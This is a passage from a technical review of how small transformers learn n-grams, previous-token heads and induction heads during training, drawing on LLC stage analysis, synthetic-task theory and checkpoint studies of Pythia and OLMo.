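Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, the expectation is over the settings that the walk visits, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the walk is biased toward low loss. If the loss is flat in many directions, it rarely rises during the walk, and the estimate is small.

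A stage boundary is a plateau in the estimated LLC. The researchers smoothed the LLC curve, took its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and put a boundary wherever the slope reached zero or a minimum close enough to zero. This method is attractive because it uses no information about n-grams or attention heads. The researchers named the stages using separate measurements made afterwards.

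The theory behind the method concerns Bayesian inference, where the most probable region of weights can switch abruptly to one with lower loss and higher LLC as data accumulates. Researchers don't yet know whether ordinary training behaves similarly. The LLC is also strictly defined only at local minima, and a model partway through training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were stable anyway, and they call the reason an open problem.

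### The five stages

| Stage | Steps | Tokens by the end | Measurement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigrams (LM1) | 0–900 | 92 million | Cross-entropy between corpus bigrams and predictions | Falls to 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value |
| Longer n-grams (LM2) | 900–6,500 | 670 million | Loss on the last token of common 3- and 4-grams | Large improvement relative to ordinary text |
| Previous-token heads (LM3) | 6,500–8,500 | 870 million | Previous-token score | Starts to rise in two first-layer heads |
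| Induction heads (LM4) | 8,500–17,000 | 1.7 billion | Prefix-matching score; gap between late and early loss | Score rises in two second-layer heads; late tokens become easier to predict |
| Convergence (LM5) | 17,000–50,000 | 5.1 billion | All of the above | No significant change found |

The KL divergence between the model's predictions and the corpus bigram distribution reached its minimum, 0.3 nats (0.43 bits), at the end of the bigram stage. As in Pythia, the model's predictions then moved away from the bigram distribution.

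The n-gram measurement is largely a test of completing split words. The tokenizer had only 5,000 tokens, cut down from GPT-2's 50,000. To collect common n-grams, the researchers ran GPT-2's full vocabulary through the smaller tokenizer and kept the first 1,000 entries that broke into $n$ pieces. They divided the model's average loss at position $n$ of ordinary text by its average loss on the last piece of these n-grams. This ratio rises only if the model improves on the n-grams faster than on text in general. In the passages they examined, the model got better at predicting tokens inside words such as "te/ll" and "mot/ion" during the bigram stage, and inside "L/in/ux", "h/on/or/able" and "f/ram/ew/ork" during the n-gram stage.

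At the start of the n-gram stage, the model also began to use position. Until about step 900, setting the positional embedding to zero barely changed the loss anywhere in the text. After that, it increased the loss more and more. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94.2% of the variance among the position vectors, so the positions lay roughly along a line. This makes it easy for one head to attend to several recent tokens at once, which is useful for n-grams.

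Previous-token scores kept rising through the induction stage, so the boundary at step 8,500 doesn't mark the point where those heads were complete. The scores of the two induction heads rose between steps 8,500 and 17,000. (The appendix that defines this score describes attention to the earlier copy of the current token, when an induction head should attend to the token after it. A separate classification that requires attention to the token after it picks out the same two heads.)

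The rise came earlier than the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues found, but later than a formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to their own models would predict. For this batch size and context length, the formula puts the start of induction heads near step 1,400, and the rise here began at about six times that step. The formula's estimates for Pythia could be off by a similar factor.

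### Learning n-grams before previous-token heads

The model spent 5,600 steps in the n-gram stage before the previous-token stage began. This long delay looks odd at first, because the model needs information from the token before the current one to predict the third piece of a word better than a bigram table can.

The way the heads were measured explains most of why they seem to form after the model learns common n-grams. The previous-token score is the average attention from the last token to the one before it in 10,000 sequences of random tokens. A head that attends strongly from "ew" to "ram" because the two often occur together would score low, since random sequences seldom contain such pairs. A head that spreads its attention over the last few tokens would also score low. The heads that form late are those that attend strongly to the preceding token regardless of which tokens are involved.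 The model must use the preceding token to some extent before then, and previous-token attention did increase somewhat among first-layer heads during the n-gram stage.

A one-layer model trained in the same way supports this reading. At step 900, the same step as in the two-layer model, it came closest to bigram predictions, began to use position and started to improve on the same n-grams. One layer of attention is therefore enough for this kind of n-gram learning, which doesn't require interaction between heads in different layers.

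Preparation for the induction circuit also started during the n-gram stage. Write $W_{QK}$ for the matrix that determines where a head attends and $W_{OV}$ for the one that determines what it copies. For a first-layer head and a second-layer head, the K-composition score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the second head's keys read from directions that the first head writes to. Among the heads that later became the induction circuit, it began to rise before step 6,500. So the link between the two layers was already strengthening before the induction pattern appeared, which is a reason not to think of previous-token heads as finished before induction heads start to develop.

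### What single heads do over training

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates an LLC for each head in the same training run. The calculation is the same except that the random walk changes only that head's weights.

To find out what each head did, they replaced its output with its average value and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. At the end of training, the first layer had two previous-token heads, a head that attended to the current token, and five "multigram" heads. The second layer had two induction heads and six multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as an ordinary n-gram, a skip n-gram like "prevent … from", or a pair of brackets. Eleven of the sixteen heads therefore mainly handled memorised patterns, even after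 the induction circuit had formed.

The LLC curves of all the heads looked similar early on and then separated. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape and size with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched the types they had assigned to the heads based on behaviour. Multigram heads with higher final LLCs had memorised more patterns. The two induction heads had nearly the same final LLC, but one formed several thousand steps before the other, so a single date for the formation of induction heads is a simplification even in a model with only two. The later head was more involved in predicting code.

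At step 8,500, when the previous-token stage ended, several heads were important for different tokens than at the end of training. Layers and heads are both numbered from zero, so 0:7 in the table means head 7 of the first layer.

| Head | Main role at step 8,500 | Main role at step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1 and 0:4 | Simple n-grams | Previous-token heads |
| 0:7 | Word-completing trigrams, as in "Fitzgerald" and "transient" | Matching brackets and quotation marks |
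| 0:0 | Attention spread over spaces; "ago" in "years ago" | Prepositional phrases; "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago" |
| 1:0 | No visible part in predicting "ago" | Numbers, hyphenated phrases and "years ago" |

The change in heads 0:1 and 0:4 is the most relevant to the order of events. By step 8,500, their previous-token scores had been rising for 2,000 steps, but the tokens that depended on them most were still parts of n-grams. Removing the heads increased the loss more during the induction stage that followed. Similarly, heads in Pythia had the attention pattern at step 512, before it had any measurable function.

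It isn't clear, though, how much the heads themselves changed. The test identifies a previous-token head partly by its contribution to repeated sequences, which is limited until there are induction heads to use its output. A head that behaved identically throughout could look like an n-gram head at step 8,500 and a previous-token head at step 50,000 because the second layer had changed. This doesn't explain head 0:7, which lost its old trigrams and took on different patterns.

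### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also argue that multigram heads in the two layers work separately at first and together later. Until about step 8,500, heads in both layers memorise simple multigrams. First-layer heads then forget some of these and pass information to second-layer heads, which learn harder patterns.

They support this with several measurements. One is an LLC computed on a one-layer model's predictions instead of real text, which indicates how much of a head's information concerns simple patterns. This LLC began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads at about the time of the proposed change. K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers then rose during the induction stage.

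The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on head 1:5, which predicts closing brackets. The researchers cut off its input from the first-layer multigram heads and left the rest of the model intact. This raised the loss on sentences with nested brackets, starting around the time they had predicted. On sentences without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.

One kind of sensitivity to several tokens at once develops after simpler n-gram learning, and it relies on first-layer heads that used to handle the simpler patterns. But the bracket test covers only one second-layer head and synthetic sentences. It shows a dependence at each checkpoint, but it doesn't establish that the harder patterns would have failed to develop if the early n-gram learning had gone differently.

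### Seeds, boundaries and missing MLPs

Hoogland and colleagues trained the model with five different seeds and found the first four stages in all of them. In three of the five, the last stage split into two more. Wang and colleagues trained three further seeds and reported that some runs had no previous-token stage.

A stage is a feature of the LLC curve, and the previous-token stage is the stretch where the LLC falls. That fall, whose cause is unknown, did not repeat, but every run still had at least one previous-token head and one induction head by the end, so these reports conflict less than they seem to. Two of the four runs had only one of each head. The seed comparison by Hoogland and colleagues repeats the LLC curves, while the detailed measurements of n-grams and heads come from the main run. The evidence that n-grams came first is therefore very detailed for one run and thinner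 across seeds.

Other boundaries would fit too. Their location depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic, and how close to zero a slope must be to count as zero. On several datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the dip ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500, and they suspect a small change in the estimator's settings. A different measure of the loss surface, based on its curvature, didn't separate the n-gram stage from the previous-token stage. In the one-layer model, the events of step 900 fell on the second LLC boundary instead of the first. Step 6,500 is therefore not a precise date for previous-token heads, but these uncertainties barely affect the order of events, which is visible in the n-gram and attention curves without drawing boundaries.

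The lack of MLPs is a more serious limit for studying detokenization. MLPs are the most likely components to combine the pieces of a word, and neither study trained a language model with MLPs. Attention can do this to a small extent, since a second-layer head's attention can depend on a combination of tokens that the first layer has brought together, but these models have no neurons that could respond to a split word. Adding MLPs might also change the order of emergence, because an MLP could use previous-token information as soon as it was available, which would favor forming previous-token heads sooner.

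The n-gram score measures only how well the model predicts a word's last piece, so it doesn't show when detokenization emerges either. Neither study examined what the model represents once it has processed that piece. The small vocabulary also splits many words that are single tokens in Pythia, so this model had unusually strong pressure to learn word completion early. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the same vocabulary made the plateau at the end of the bigram stage more prominent, since each bigram is more frequent when there are fewer tokens.

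## Synthetic tasks and theory on why the steps come in order

Two-layer models trained on text learned common n-grams first, then developed previous-token heads, then induction heads. Those measurements don't explain the order. Explaining it is hard partly because nobody can write down the best possible prediction for ordinary text, and because a model can reach a correct prediction in several ways. For example, a model that predicts "Obama" after "Barack" may have stored the pair in its weights or copied it from earlier in the passage.

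Researchers can avoid this by generating sequences from a rule they choose. They can then calculate exactly what each strategy would predict, compare the model's predictions with each one, and change the rule to make a strategy useless. The models are small enough that researchers can derive some of the gradients by hand. In two of the four studies below, the layer that uses information about the preceding token starts to learn before the layer that supplies it, which complicates the usual account that a previous-token head forms first and an induction head then builds on it.

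### A task with two kinds of bigram

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, generated sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. They sampled most characters based on the previous one, using probabilities counted from a Shakespeare text. These global bigrams are the same in every sequence. A few "trigger" characters instead each have a single successor throughout a sequence, which is redrawn for the next one. For example, if "a" is a trigger and its successor is "b", then "b" follows every "a" in that sequence.

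To predict what follows a trigger, the model has to look back at the trigger's earlier occurrence. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer made these predictions with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. With fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to those characters, so it had learned a list of tokens to match rather than a general rule.

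### Weight matrices as associative memories

To see which part learned when, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model. They gave every token and position a random vector and froze those vectors for the whole of training. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In the 128 dimensions used here, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.09 in size. A matrix can therefore store a list of pairs,

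$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^{\top}, \qquad v_j^{\top} W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij},$$

where $u_i$ is an input vector, $v_j$ an output vector and $\alpha_{ij}$ the strength of the link between them. Gradient descent naturally produces matrices of this form, since each step adds multiples of $v_j u_i^{\top}$. The simplified model trains only four matrices.

| Matrix | Where it sits | Pairs it needs to store |
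|---|---|---|
| Previous-token matrix, $W_K^1$ | First attention layer | Each position with the position before it |
| Matching matrix, $W_K^2$ | Second attention layer | Each token with the copy of it that the first layer writes |
| Output matrix, $W_O^2$ | Second attention layer | Each attended token with a prediction of the same token |
| Feed-forward matrix, $W_F$ | After the second attention layer | Each current token with its likely successors |

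The researchers could then test each matrix directly by counting how many of its pairs it ranked correctly. For the feed-forward matrix, they instead measured the KL divergence from the global bigrams.

When all four matrices trained together, the feed-forward matrix learned the global bigrams early in training. The output matrix also improved quickly, but this only mildly affected predictions after triggers. The complete induction mechanism took longer to develop, which the researchers attributed to slower learning in the two matrices that control attention.

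### The second layer learns first

Next they removed the feed-forward matrix, trained only on the tokens that follow a repeated trigger, and froze some of the remaining matrices for the first 300 iterations. While the output matrix was frozen, the previous-token and matching matrices learned nothing. When they froze those two instead, the output matrix still learned the right pairs, but accuracy stayed poor. The matching matrix learned more easily with the previous-token matrix frozen than the previous-token matrix did with the matching matrix frozen.

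In this task, the output matrix is learned first, then the matching matrix, then the previous-token matrix. This is the reverse of the order in which information passes through the circuit, and it differs from the simple account in which the previous-token head comes first. The evidence is strong for the output matrix and weaker for the other two, because a freezing test measures how easily one matrix learns without another. The two attention matrices also seemed to learn better together, possibly because progress in each gives the other a clearer signal.

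The gradients suggest a reason. Bietti and colleagues worked through a simplified case with one trigger per sequence, tokens that are otherwise uniformly random, and a loss taken only at the trigger's second occurrence. One gradient step on the output matrix, starting from zero, gives

$$W_O^2 \propto \sum_k w_U(k)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y = k] - \mathbb{E}[x]\big)^{\top},$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $w_U(k)$ is the output vector for token $k$, and $x$ is what attention delivers. Attention is even at the start, so $x$ is just an average over the sequence. But that average carries a faint clue. If the answer is $k$, then $k$ must be somewhere in the sequence, since it followed the trigger the first time. Take a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a sequence of 50. A given token turns up about half a time on average, and the answer about one and a half times. Whatever doesn't depend on the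 answer cancels in the subtraction, and the matrix learns to turn each attended token into a prediction of that token. The model's predictions are still close to random, because nothing yet separates the answer from the other tokens in the sequence.

From here on, paying more attention to the answer's position lowers the loss. To learn this, the matching matrix needs a signal that identifies that position, and a first layer with perfectly even attention already provides a weak one. Its output at each position is the average of the tokens so far, so a trigger's share of the output shrinks as more tokens follow it. In a sequence of 100 tokens with the trigger at position 49, the trigger makes up 2% of the average at position 50, where the answer is, compared with a mean of about 0.7% across all positions. That difference is enough for the matching matrix to start linking the trigger to itself,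 even though no previous-token head exists yet.

Training the previous-token matrix can now make a large difference. If the first layer at position 50 attended only to position 49, the trigger's share there would rise from 2% to 100%. The gradient for this change includes the matching and output matrices as factors, so it is little more than noise until those matrices are partly trained.

The proof takes one gradient step on each matrix, in this order. It shows that learning can proceed this way, but not that training all the matrices at once would produce the same order. The proof also relies on a simplified model, but on this task the curves for each matrix looked similar with trained embeddings, a nonlinear MLP and layer normalisation.

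Standard attention scores would probably not reveal this order. If the matching matrix is ready while the first layer still attends evenly, the second-layer head attends to every position from the trigger's first appearance onwards, which would barely raise a prefix-matching score. The score would jump only once the previous-token matrix sharpened, so a study of attention patterns would show the two heads forming together, or in the textbook order, even though the induction head's weights were ready earlier. Hoogland and colleagues' measurement of K-composition in a text-trained model fits this account, since the link between the layers began to strengthen before the previous-token stage.

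### Markov chains and the unigram plateau

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) designed a task with no global bigrams. Each training sequence has 100 tokens, usually with only two or three symbols, and comes from its own Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The researchers draw each chain's probabilities at random, so all unigram and bigram statistics are counts within one context.

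Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A A B A, and the model must give a probability that B comes next. With no information, that probability is 0.5. The in-context unigram strategy uses the share of B so far, which is 3 out of 8, or 0.38. The in-context bigram strategy looks only at what followed A. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is the number of transitions from $i$, and there are $k$ symbols, the best estimate is

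$$\hat{P}(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}.$$

B followed A three times out of four, so the estimate is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 0.67$.

Two-layer attention-only transformers moved through these strategies in turn. Their predictions started uniform and soon came close to the unigram strategy. The loss then stayed nearly flat for a long time before dropping quickly to about the level of the bigram strategy. The phases came in the same order across ten random seeds, though the timing of the second drop varied. By the end, the attention patterns in the two layers matched the usual induction circuit. One-layer models never improved beyond the unigram level, even with eight times as much training. A version with three heads per layer, trained on chains where the next symbol depends on the last two, also plateaued at the bigram level along the way.

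### How the two layers align

Edelman and colleagues explain the phases with a minimal model that has only two sets of weights. Its score for symbol $i$ at position $p$ is

$$f_{p,i} = \sum_{t' \le p} \mathbb{1}\{x_{t'} = i\} \sum_{s \le t'} v_{t'-s+1}\, W_k[x_p, x_s].$$

The vector $v$ replaces the first layer, with $v_1$ the weight on the token at the same position, $v_2$ the weight on the one before it, and so on. The matrix $W_k$ replaces the second layer and determines which symbols match. If the only nonzero entry of $v$ is $v_2 = 1$ and $W_k$ is the identity matrix, the score is the number of times $i$ has followed the current symbol. If instead the only nonzero entry is $v_1 = 1$ and every entry of $W_k$ is 1, the score is the number of times $i$ has occurred.

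In the two-symbol case, if all the weights start equal, one gradient step raises the diagonal of $W_k$ about four times as much as the other entries, so the second layer begins to match each symbol with itself. The same step moves $v$ in an unhelpful direction, increasing $v_1$ the most and entries further back less. If $W_k$ has hardly moved yet, this combination is close to the unigram solution. At the next step, the gradient for $v$ contains a new term, proportional to how far the diagonal of $W_k$ exceeds the rest, and $v_2$ becomes the largest entry. The gradient that creates previous-token attention therefore depends on how much the second layer has already learned.

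In the calculation, the other even entries of $v$ also grow, so the first layer partly attends three or five places back, which has no use in this task. The researchers found the same alternating pattern in their transformers shortly before the second drop in loss. This match is the best sign that the minimal model captures something about real training, since there seems to be little reason to expect the pattern without the calculation.

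The minimal model matches transformers less closely in other respects. The researchers say the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in transformers than in the minimal model. The minimal model also spends little or no time at the unigram plateau, which it is meant to explain. The researchers also prove that two gradient steps can reach the bigram solution, but they switch to specially chosen chains for the second step. They suggest that different learning rates for the two steps might explain the long plateau, but the main text and the appendix differ on which step needs the higher rate.

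### Do unigrams delay the bigram solution?

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram phase helps or hinders learning by training transformers on a range of two-symbol chains and testing all of them on the original mixture. At one extreme, knowing the current symbol gives almost no information about the next, so predicting from unigram frequencies is the best strategy. At the other, both symbols are about equally common in the long run, so unigram predictions are hardly better than random guessing. Models trained on chains of the second kind learned much faster and had no long plateau. The gradient calculation is consistent with this result, since on such chains the first step no longer pushes $v$ strongly towards the current token.

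The result suggests that a simple, partly correct solution can delay learning of a better one. But this change to the chains also makes bigrams more useful. In the original mixture, the chance that A comes next differs by a third on average depending on the current symbol, compared with about a half where unigrams are useless. A stronger bigram signal would speed up learning even if the unigram solution had never caused a delay, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing that solution.

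Global bigrams in the Shakespeare task seem to have a milder effect. A separate matrix learns them, and after that most of the remaining loss comes from the triggers, which should help the induction circuit. The bigrams interfered only when Bietti and colleagues also drew the triggers' successors from them. The output and matching matrices then learned less well, probably because the feed-forward matrix was already predicting many of the answers, while the previous-token matrix did about as well as before. Whether an early step delays a later one may therefore depend on whether they involve the same weights or the same predictions.

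### From a fixed distance to a match

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, give the most exact account of timing, for a very simple task. The tokens are random numbers, and the model has two outputs. One must equal the number two places before the current one. The paper calls this a 4-gram, because the next token depends on the last three. The other output must behave like an induction head. The paper proves that training on this task has four phases:

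1. The model learns nearly all of the 4-gram part in a short, fixed time, while at least 99% of the initial loss on the induction part remains.
2. Progress on the induction part stalls.
3. The induction part improves suddenly.
4. Both losses fall towards zero.

The plateau and the sudden improvement both take time in proportion to

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\, L \,\log(1/\sigma)}{w^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the 4-gram part relative to the induction part, $L$ is the length of the sequence, $\sigma$ is the initial size of the weights, and $w$ determines how sharply the target matches similar tokens.

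The formula reflects two causes. The first is that attending by distance and attending by content depend on weights in different ways. To attend by distance, the model adjusts a position parameter that enters the attention score directly, so it learns quickly from the start. To attend by content, it uses the product of a query weight and a key weight, and the gradient for each is proportional to the other. When both are tiny, they grow exponentially but slowly at first. A weight that starts at 0.01 needs about six doublings to pass 0.6, and one that starts at 0.0001 needs nearly seven more, which is why the formula contains $\log(1/\sigma)$. The second cause is that the induction part contributes less to the loss, by a factor that shrinks as the sequence gets longer, so its gradient is weaker.

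In this theory, the early step doesn't affect the later one. Separate heads learn the two parts and their equations decouple, so the order depends only on how fast each part is learned. A larger $\alpha$ lengthens the plateau because it gives the induction part a smaller share of the target, not because the 4-gram part interferes with it. This explanation differs from the one for Markov chains, and a plateau in a loss curve isn't enough to tell them apart.

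The theory also does not explain when previous-token heads form. Wang, Yu and colleagues impose the order by training the first layer alone until it attends perfectly to the previous token, and only then training the second.

### A task with nothing simpler to learn

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, remove the easier solutions. The context is a row of random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$. The experimenter picks a hidden position $t_0$ and gives the model a query and a target,

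$$e = C e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices, and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. The model must find the vector correlated with the query and return a version of the one after it. Since every vector is new and independent, there are no token frequencies or pairs to memorise.

Transformers' loss still plateaued, dropped sharply, then plateaued again. The highest previous-token score among the heads and the highest induction score both stayed near chance, then rose together as the loss fell. This held for every model that solved the task, across depths of 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. The previous-token head was always in an earlier layer than the induction head, though this doesn't show that it formed earlier in training.

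The plateau appeared here even though there was no unigram solution to settle on, so a plateau is weaker evidence that a simpler solution delayed learning. It could just as well come from slow growth from small weights, or from layers that each learn little until the other becomes useful. The simultaneous rise doesn't settle the order of learning either, because an induction head can have the right weights before its attention looks right.

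The circuit also worked on inputs other than the random vectors. The researchers froze the attention layers, trained new input and output layers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and reached 90% accuracy with no more than a third of the computation needed to train from scratch. Their theory covers only half of the circuit, because it assumes a finished previous-token head and follows only the matching weights. Under further technical conditions, if the loss goes to zero, these weights keep growing in the direction that best separates the true match from all the others, and attention becomes all-or-nothing. This explains why a successful induction head would sharpen, but it doesn't explain which head forms first.

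### What the theories predict about order

| Study | Simpler solution | Order within the induction circuit | Basis for that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Global bigrams | Output, then matching, then previous-token matrix | Freezing experiments, and gradient steps taken in this order |
| Edelman and colleagues | In-context unigrams | Matching before previous-token attention | Derived for a minimal model, less clear in transformers |
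| Wang, Yu and colleagues | Copying from a fixed distance | Previous-token attention before matching | Imposed by training the first layer first |
| Gonon and colleagues | None | Both scores rise together | Observed in transformers, while the theory assumes the previous-token head |

In all three studies, models learn a simpler solution before the induction circuit wherever one exists. The studies use different data and different kinds of simple solution, and their result agrees with findings from models trained on text. Only the first two studies predict which layer of the circuit models learn first, and both predict that it is the second layer.

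That prediction may not hold for text, because it depends on an artificial feature of the data. In the Shakespeare and Markov-chain tasks, the token before the current one is useful only through the induction circuit, so the previous-token weights can be learned only after the second layer's. In ordinary text, seeing "keep" before "in" helps a model predict "mind" without any induction head. Attending to the previous token therefore reduces the loss directly, so it could be learned much earlier. This direct benefit could also produce heads that attend to the previous token only for certain pairs, which the text-trained models seem to have had before their general previous-token heads formed.

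Natural text differs in other ways that affect timing more than order. Token frequencies vary enormously, whereas the proofs assume uniform or Gaussian data, so a model of text will learn some associations thousands of steps before others, with no single point in training when it learns them all. Bietti and colleagues saw this on a small scale when rare triggers slowed the formation of the induction circuit. A real corpus also contains a huge number of separate n-grams to learn, whereas copying the number two places back takes only two parameters once the first layer is trained. The speed at which a model learns to copy is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it would memorise a corpus. In a full-size model, many heads and layers can also share a function. Even with four heads per layer on the Shakespeare task, induction was spread across several heads.

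None of the four tasks contains words split into pieces, so none predicts when detokenization forms. The associative-memory view helps explain what detokenization would require. A linear matrix that receives "R" and "alph" together returns the sum of what it returns for each, $W u_R + W u_{alph}$, and can't produce a separate vector for the whole name. Bietti and colleagues point out that a neuron with a threshold can. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 0.75 and reads the direction $(u_R + u_{alph})/\sqrt{2}$, where $u_R$ marks "R" as the previous token and $u_{alph}$ marks "alph" as the current one. With the combined vector scaled to unit length, the neuron's input is 1 when both are present, so it is active. When "alph" follows some other token, the input is about 0.5 and the neuron is inactive.

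Such a neuron is a multi-token feature. It needs attention to bring "R" to the position of "alph", which suggests that previous-token information has to come first. This is not certain, because the matching matrix seemed to have the same requirement, yet it could start learning from the faint traces left by evenly spread attention. Bietti and colleagues leave the question of how training would produce such neurons to future work.

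## Attention heads tracked across the checkpoints of larger models

Researchers can check whether larger models trained on ordinary text form previous-token heads earlier than the synthetic tasks suggest by scoring the heads of public models at their saved checkpoints. Xu did this for Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B in a single-author preprint of June 2026. (OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.) The evidence from Pythia, which is better dated, weakly suggests that previous-token heads formed before induction heads. OLMo appears to show the reverse in the main table of dates, with induction heads forming long before previous-token heads, but this results from how Xu counted the heads.

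### The selectivity ratio

Each of the 2,000 test sequences has 256 tokens. A random pair A B occurs somewhere in the filler, and the sequence ends with a second A. Xu measured where every head attends from that last A. An induction head should attend to B, and a previous-token head should attend to the last token of the filler.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion paper on the method, gives the formula for each head's score:

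$$\mathrm{sel} = \frac{a}{1/(T-k)},$$

where $a$ is the attention to the target, $T$ the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, no head could score above 255. Yet the same paper reports a previous-token score of 98 million for one head in Pythia 1B. The calculation seems instead to have divided by the attention that the head actually pays to an average non-target position, which gives

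$$\mathrm{sel} = \frac{a\,(T-k)}{1-a}.$$

By the second formula, Xu's thresholds of 50 for induction heads and 100 for previous-token heads correspond to about 16% and 28% of a head's attention, which is somewhat lower than an even baseline would imply. Xu also uses a looser threshold of 30, or about 11%, to sort heads into types. The ratio exaggerates differences between heads that are already very selective, since an increase from 99% to 99.99% of attention multiplies the ratio by a hundred.

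Scoring heads at a single position adds some noise. In a 124-million-parameter model, Xu repeated the classification at five positions, and seven of the nine previous-token heads kept their label at all five.

### Three induction heads, thirty previous-token heads

The table gives the first sampled checkpoint at which each model reached a milestone, in tokens of training.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
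|---|---|---|---|
| *Earliest checkpoint sampled* | *2 million* | *2 billion* | *20 billion* |
| 3 or more induction heads (ratio of 50) | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| 5 or more induction heads (ratio of 50) | 6 billion | never | 20 billion |
| 30 or more heads attending to the current token (ratio of 30) | 6 billion | 52 billion | 20 billion |
| 30 or more previous-token heads (ratio of 30) | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |
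| Half of all heads attending to the first token (ratio of 30) | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

OLMo is the only model that reached the induction and previous-token milestones at different times, with the previous-token milestone coming after five times as much training. But the induction milestone requires only three heads, while the previous-token milestone requires thirty. By the end of training, none of these models has more than four induction heads at a ratio of 50, so they would probably never reach a thirty-head induction milestone. Thirty is a high bar for previous-token heads too, since the finished OLMo has only eleven with a ratio of 50 or more. The row for heads that attend to the current token shows the same effect. Attending to the current token doesn't depend on another head, but OLMo reached thirty such heads only at 52 billion tokens, also after the induction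 milestone.

The milestone of thirty heads is also a larger share of the heads in Pythia 1B (23% of 128) than in each of the other two models (12% of 256).

A fairer comparison would use the point in training when the first previous-token head formed. Xu marks these points only on plots, but according to the caption, the induction and previous-token circuits both formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in every model. OLMo trained on 3,048 billion tokens, so 2.1% is 64 billion, and the last sampled checkpoint before that is at 52 billion. OLMo therefore had a strongly selective previous-token head by 52 billion tokens, less than half of the 117 billion in the table. The head could have formed by 10 billion tokens, which would put it before the induction milestone.

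The most selective previous-token head in the finished OLMo is 11:10 (layer 11, head 10), and the three induction heads are 2:11, 4:12 and 12:8. Information only flows to later layers, so 11:10 can't be part of the circuit behind 2:11 or 4:12. Even if we knew when 11:10 formed, that might not tell us whether OLMo's previous-token heads came before its induction heads. We would need to know when heads 0:5, 0:6 and 1:2 formed. They are in early enough layers to feed all three induction heads, and their final ratios are between 239 and 654.

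A true reversal would also be surprising, given how the finished models work. In each model, Xu removed the eight or nine heads that passed the previous-token threshold and measured how often the model correctly predicted B.

| Model | Accuracy on B | After removing previous-token heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
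| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

This fits the standard circuit, in which induction heads need previous-token information. But the evidence is weak for OLMo, where 1% accuracy means 20 correct answers out of 2,000. The controls are also questionable. The figures in the last column are identical to those Xu reports as controls for removing induction heads, although that experiment removed fewer heads, partly in different layers. In a separate check on Pythia 1B, accuracy after removing random heads ranged from 0.65% to 28.3% across eight draws. Dependence at the end of training also doesn't prove that the first induction heads, which formed billions of tokens earlier, relied on the same route.

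### Induction heads before the milestone

OLMoE's public checkpoints don't show the order in which it reached the induction and previous-token milestones, because it had already reached them all by the first one. That checkpoint comes well after the range of 64 million to 3 billion tokens in which induction heads emerge, according to earlier work cited by Aoyama and colleagues.

Pythia has early enough checkpoints, but Xu's main sample skips from step 512 to step 3,000. Head 4:4, the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B, had a ratio of 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000. A separate table, made to check for noise, includes step 1,000, where the most induction-selective head already had a ratio of 125, two and a half times the threshold. The highest ratio at that step for randomly chosen target positions, used as a control, was 7.3. So Pythia 1B had at least one induction head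 by 2.1 billion tokens, a third of the 6 billion in the main table.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* found highly selective previous-token heads at Pythia step 512. According to Xu's account of how the circuit changed over training, no head in Pythia 1B had passed the induction threshold by then. The previous-token attention pattern therefore seems to have come first, with the induction pattern following by step 1,000. Together, these results are the best evidence on which pattern comes first in a model with MLPs trained on ordinary text. The conclusion is weaker, however, because the two studies used different scoring methods and the previous-token heads had no measurable function yet at step 512.

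Xu's figures for the first induction heads also conflict with each other. For Pythia, one table shows a head from the final induction circuit passing the threshold at 0.5 billion tokens, but the account of changes in the circuit puts the first head at 6 billion. For OLMo, the first induction head appears at 2 billion tokens in one place and at about 10 billion in another. The milestone of three heads at 23 billion tokens is also hard to explain, because one of OLMo's final three heads passed the threshold only at the end of training and Xu says that none dropped out. These conflicts are another reason not to infer an order from the OLMo column.

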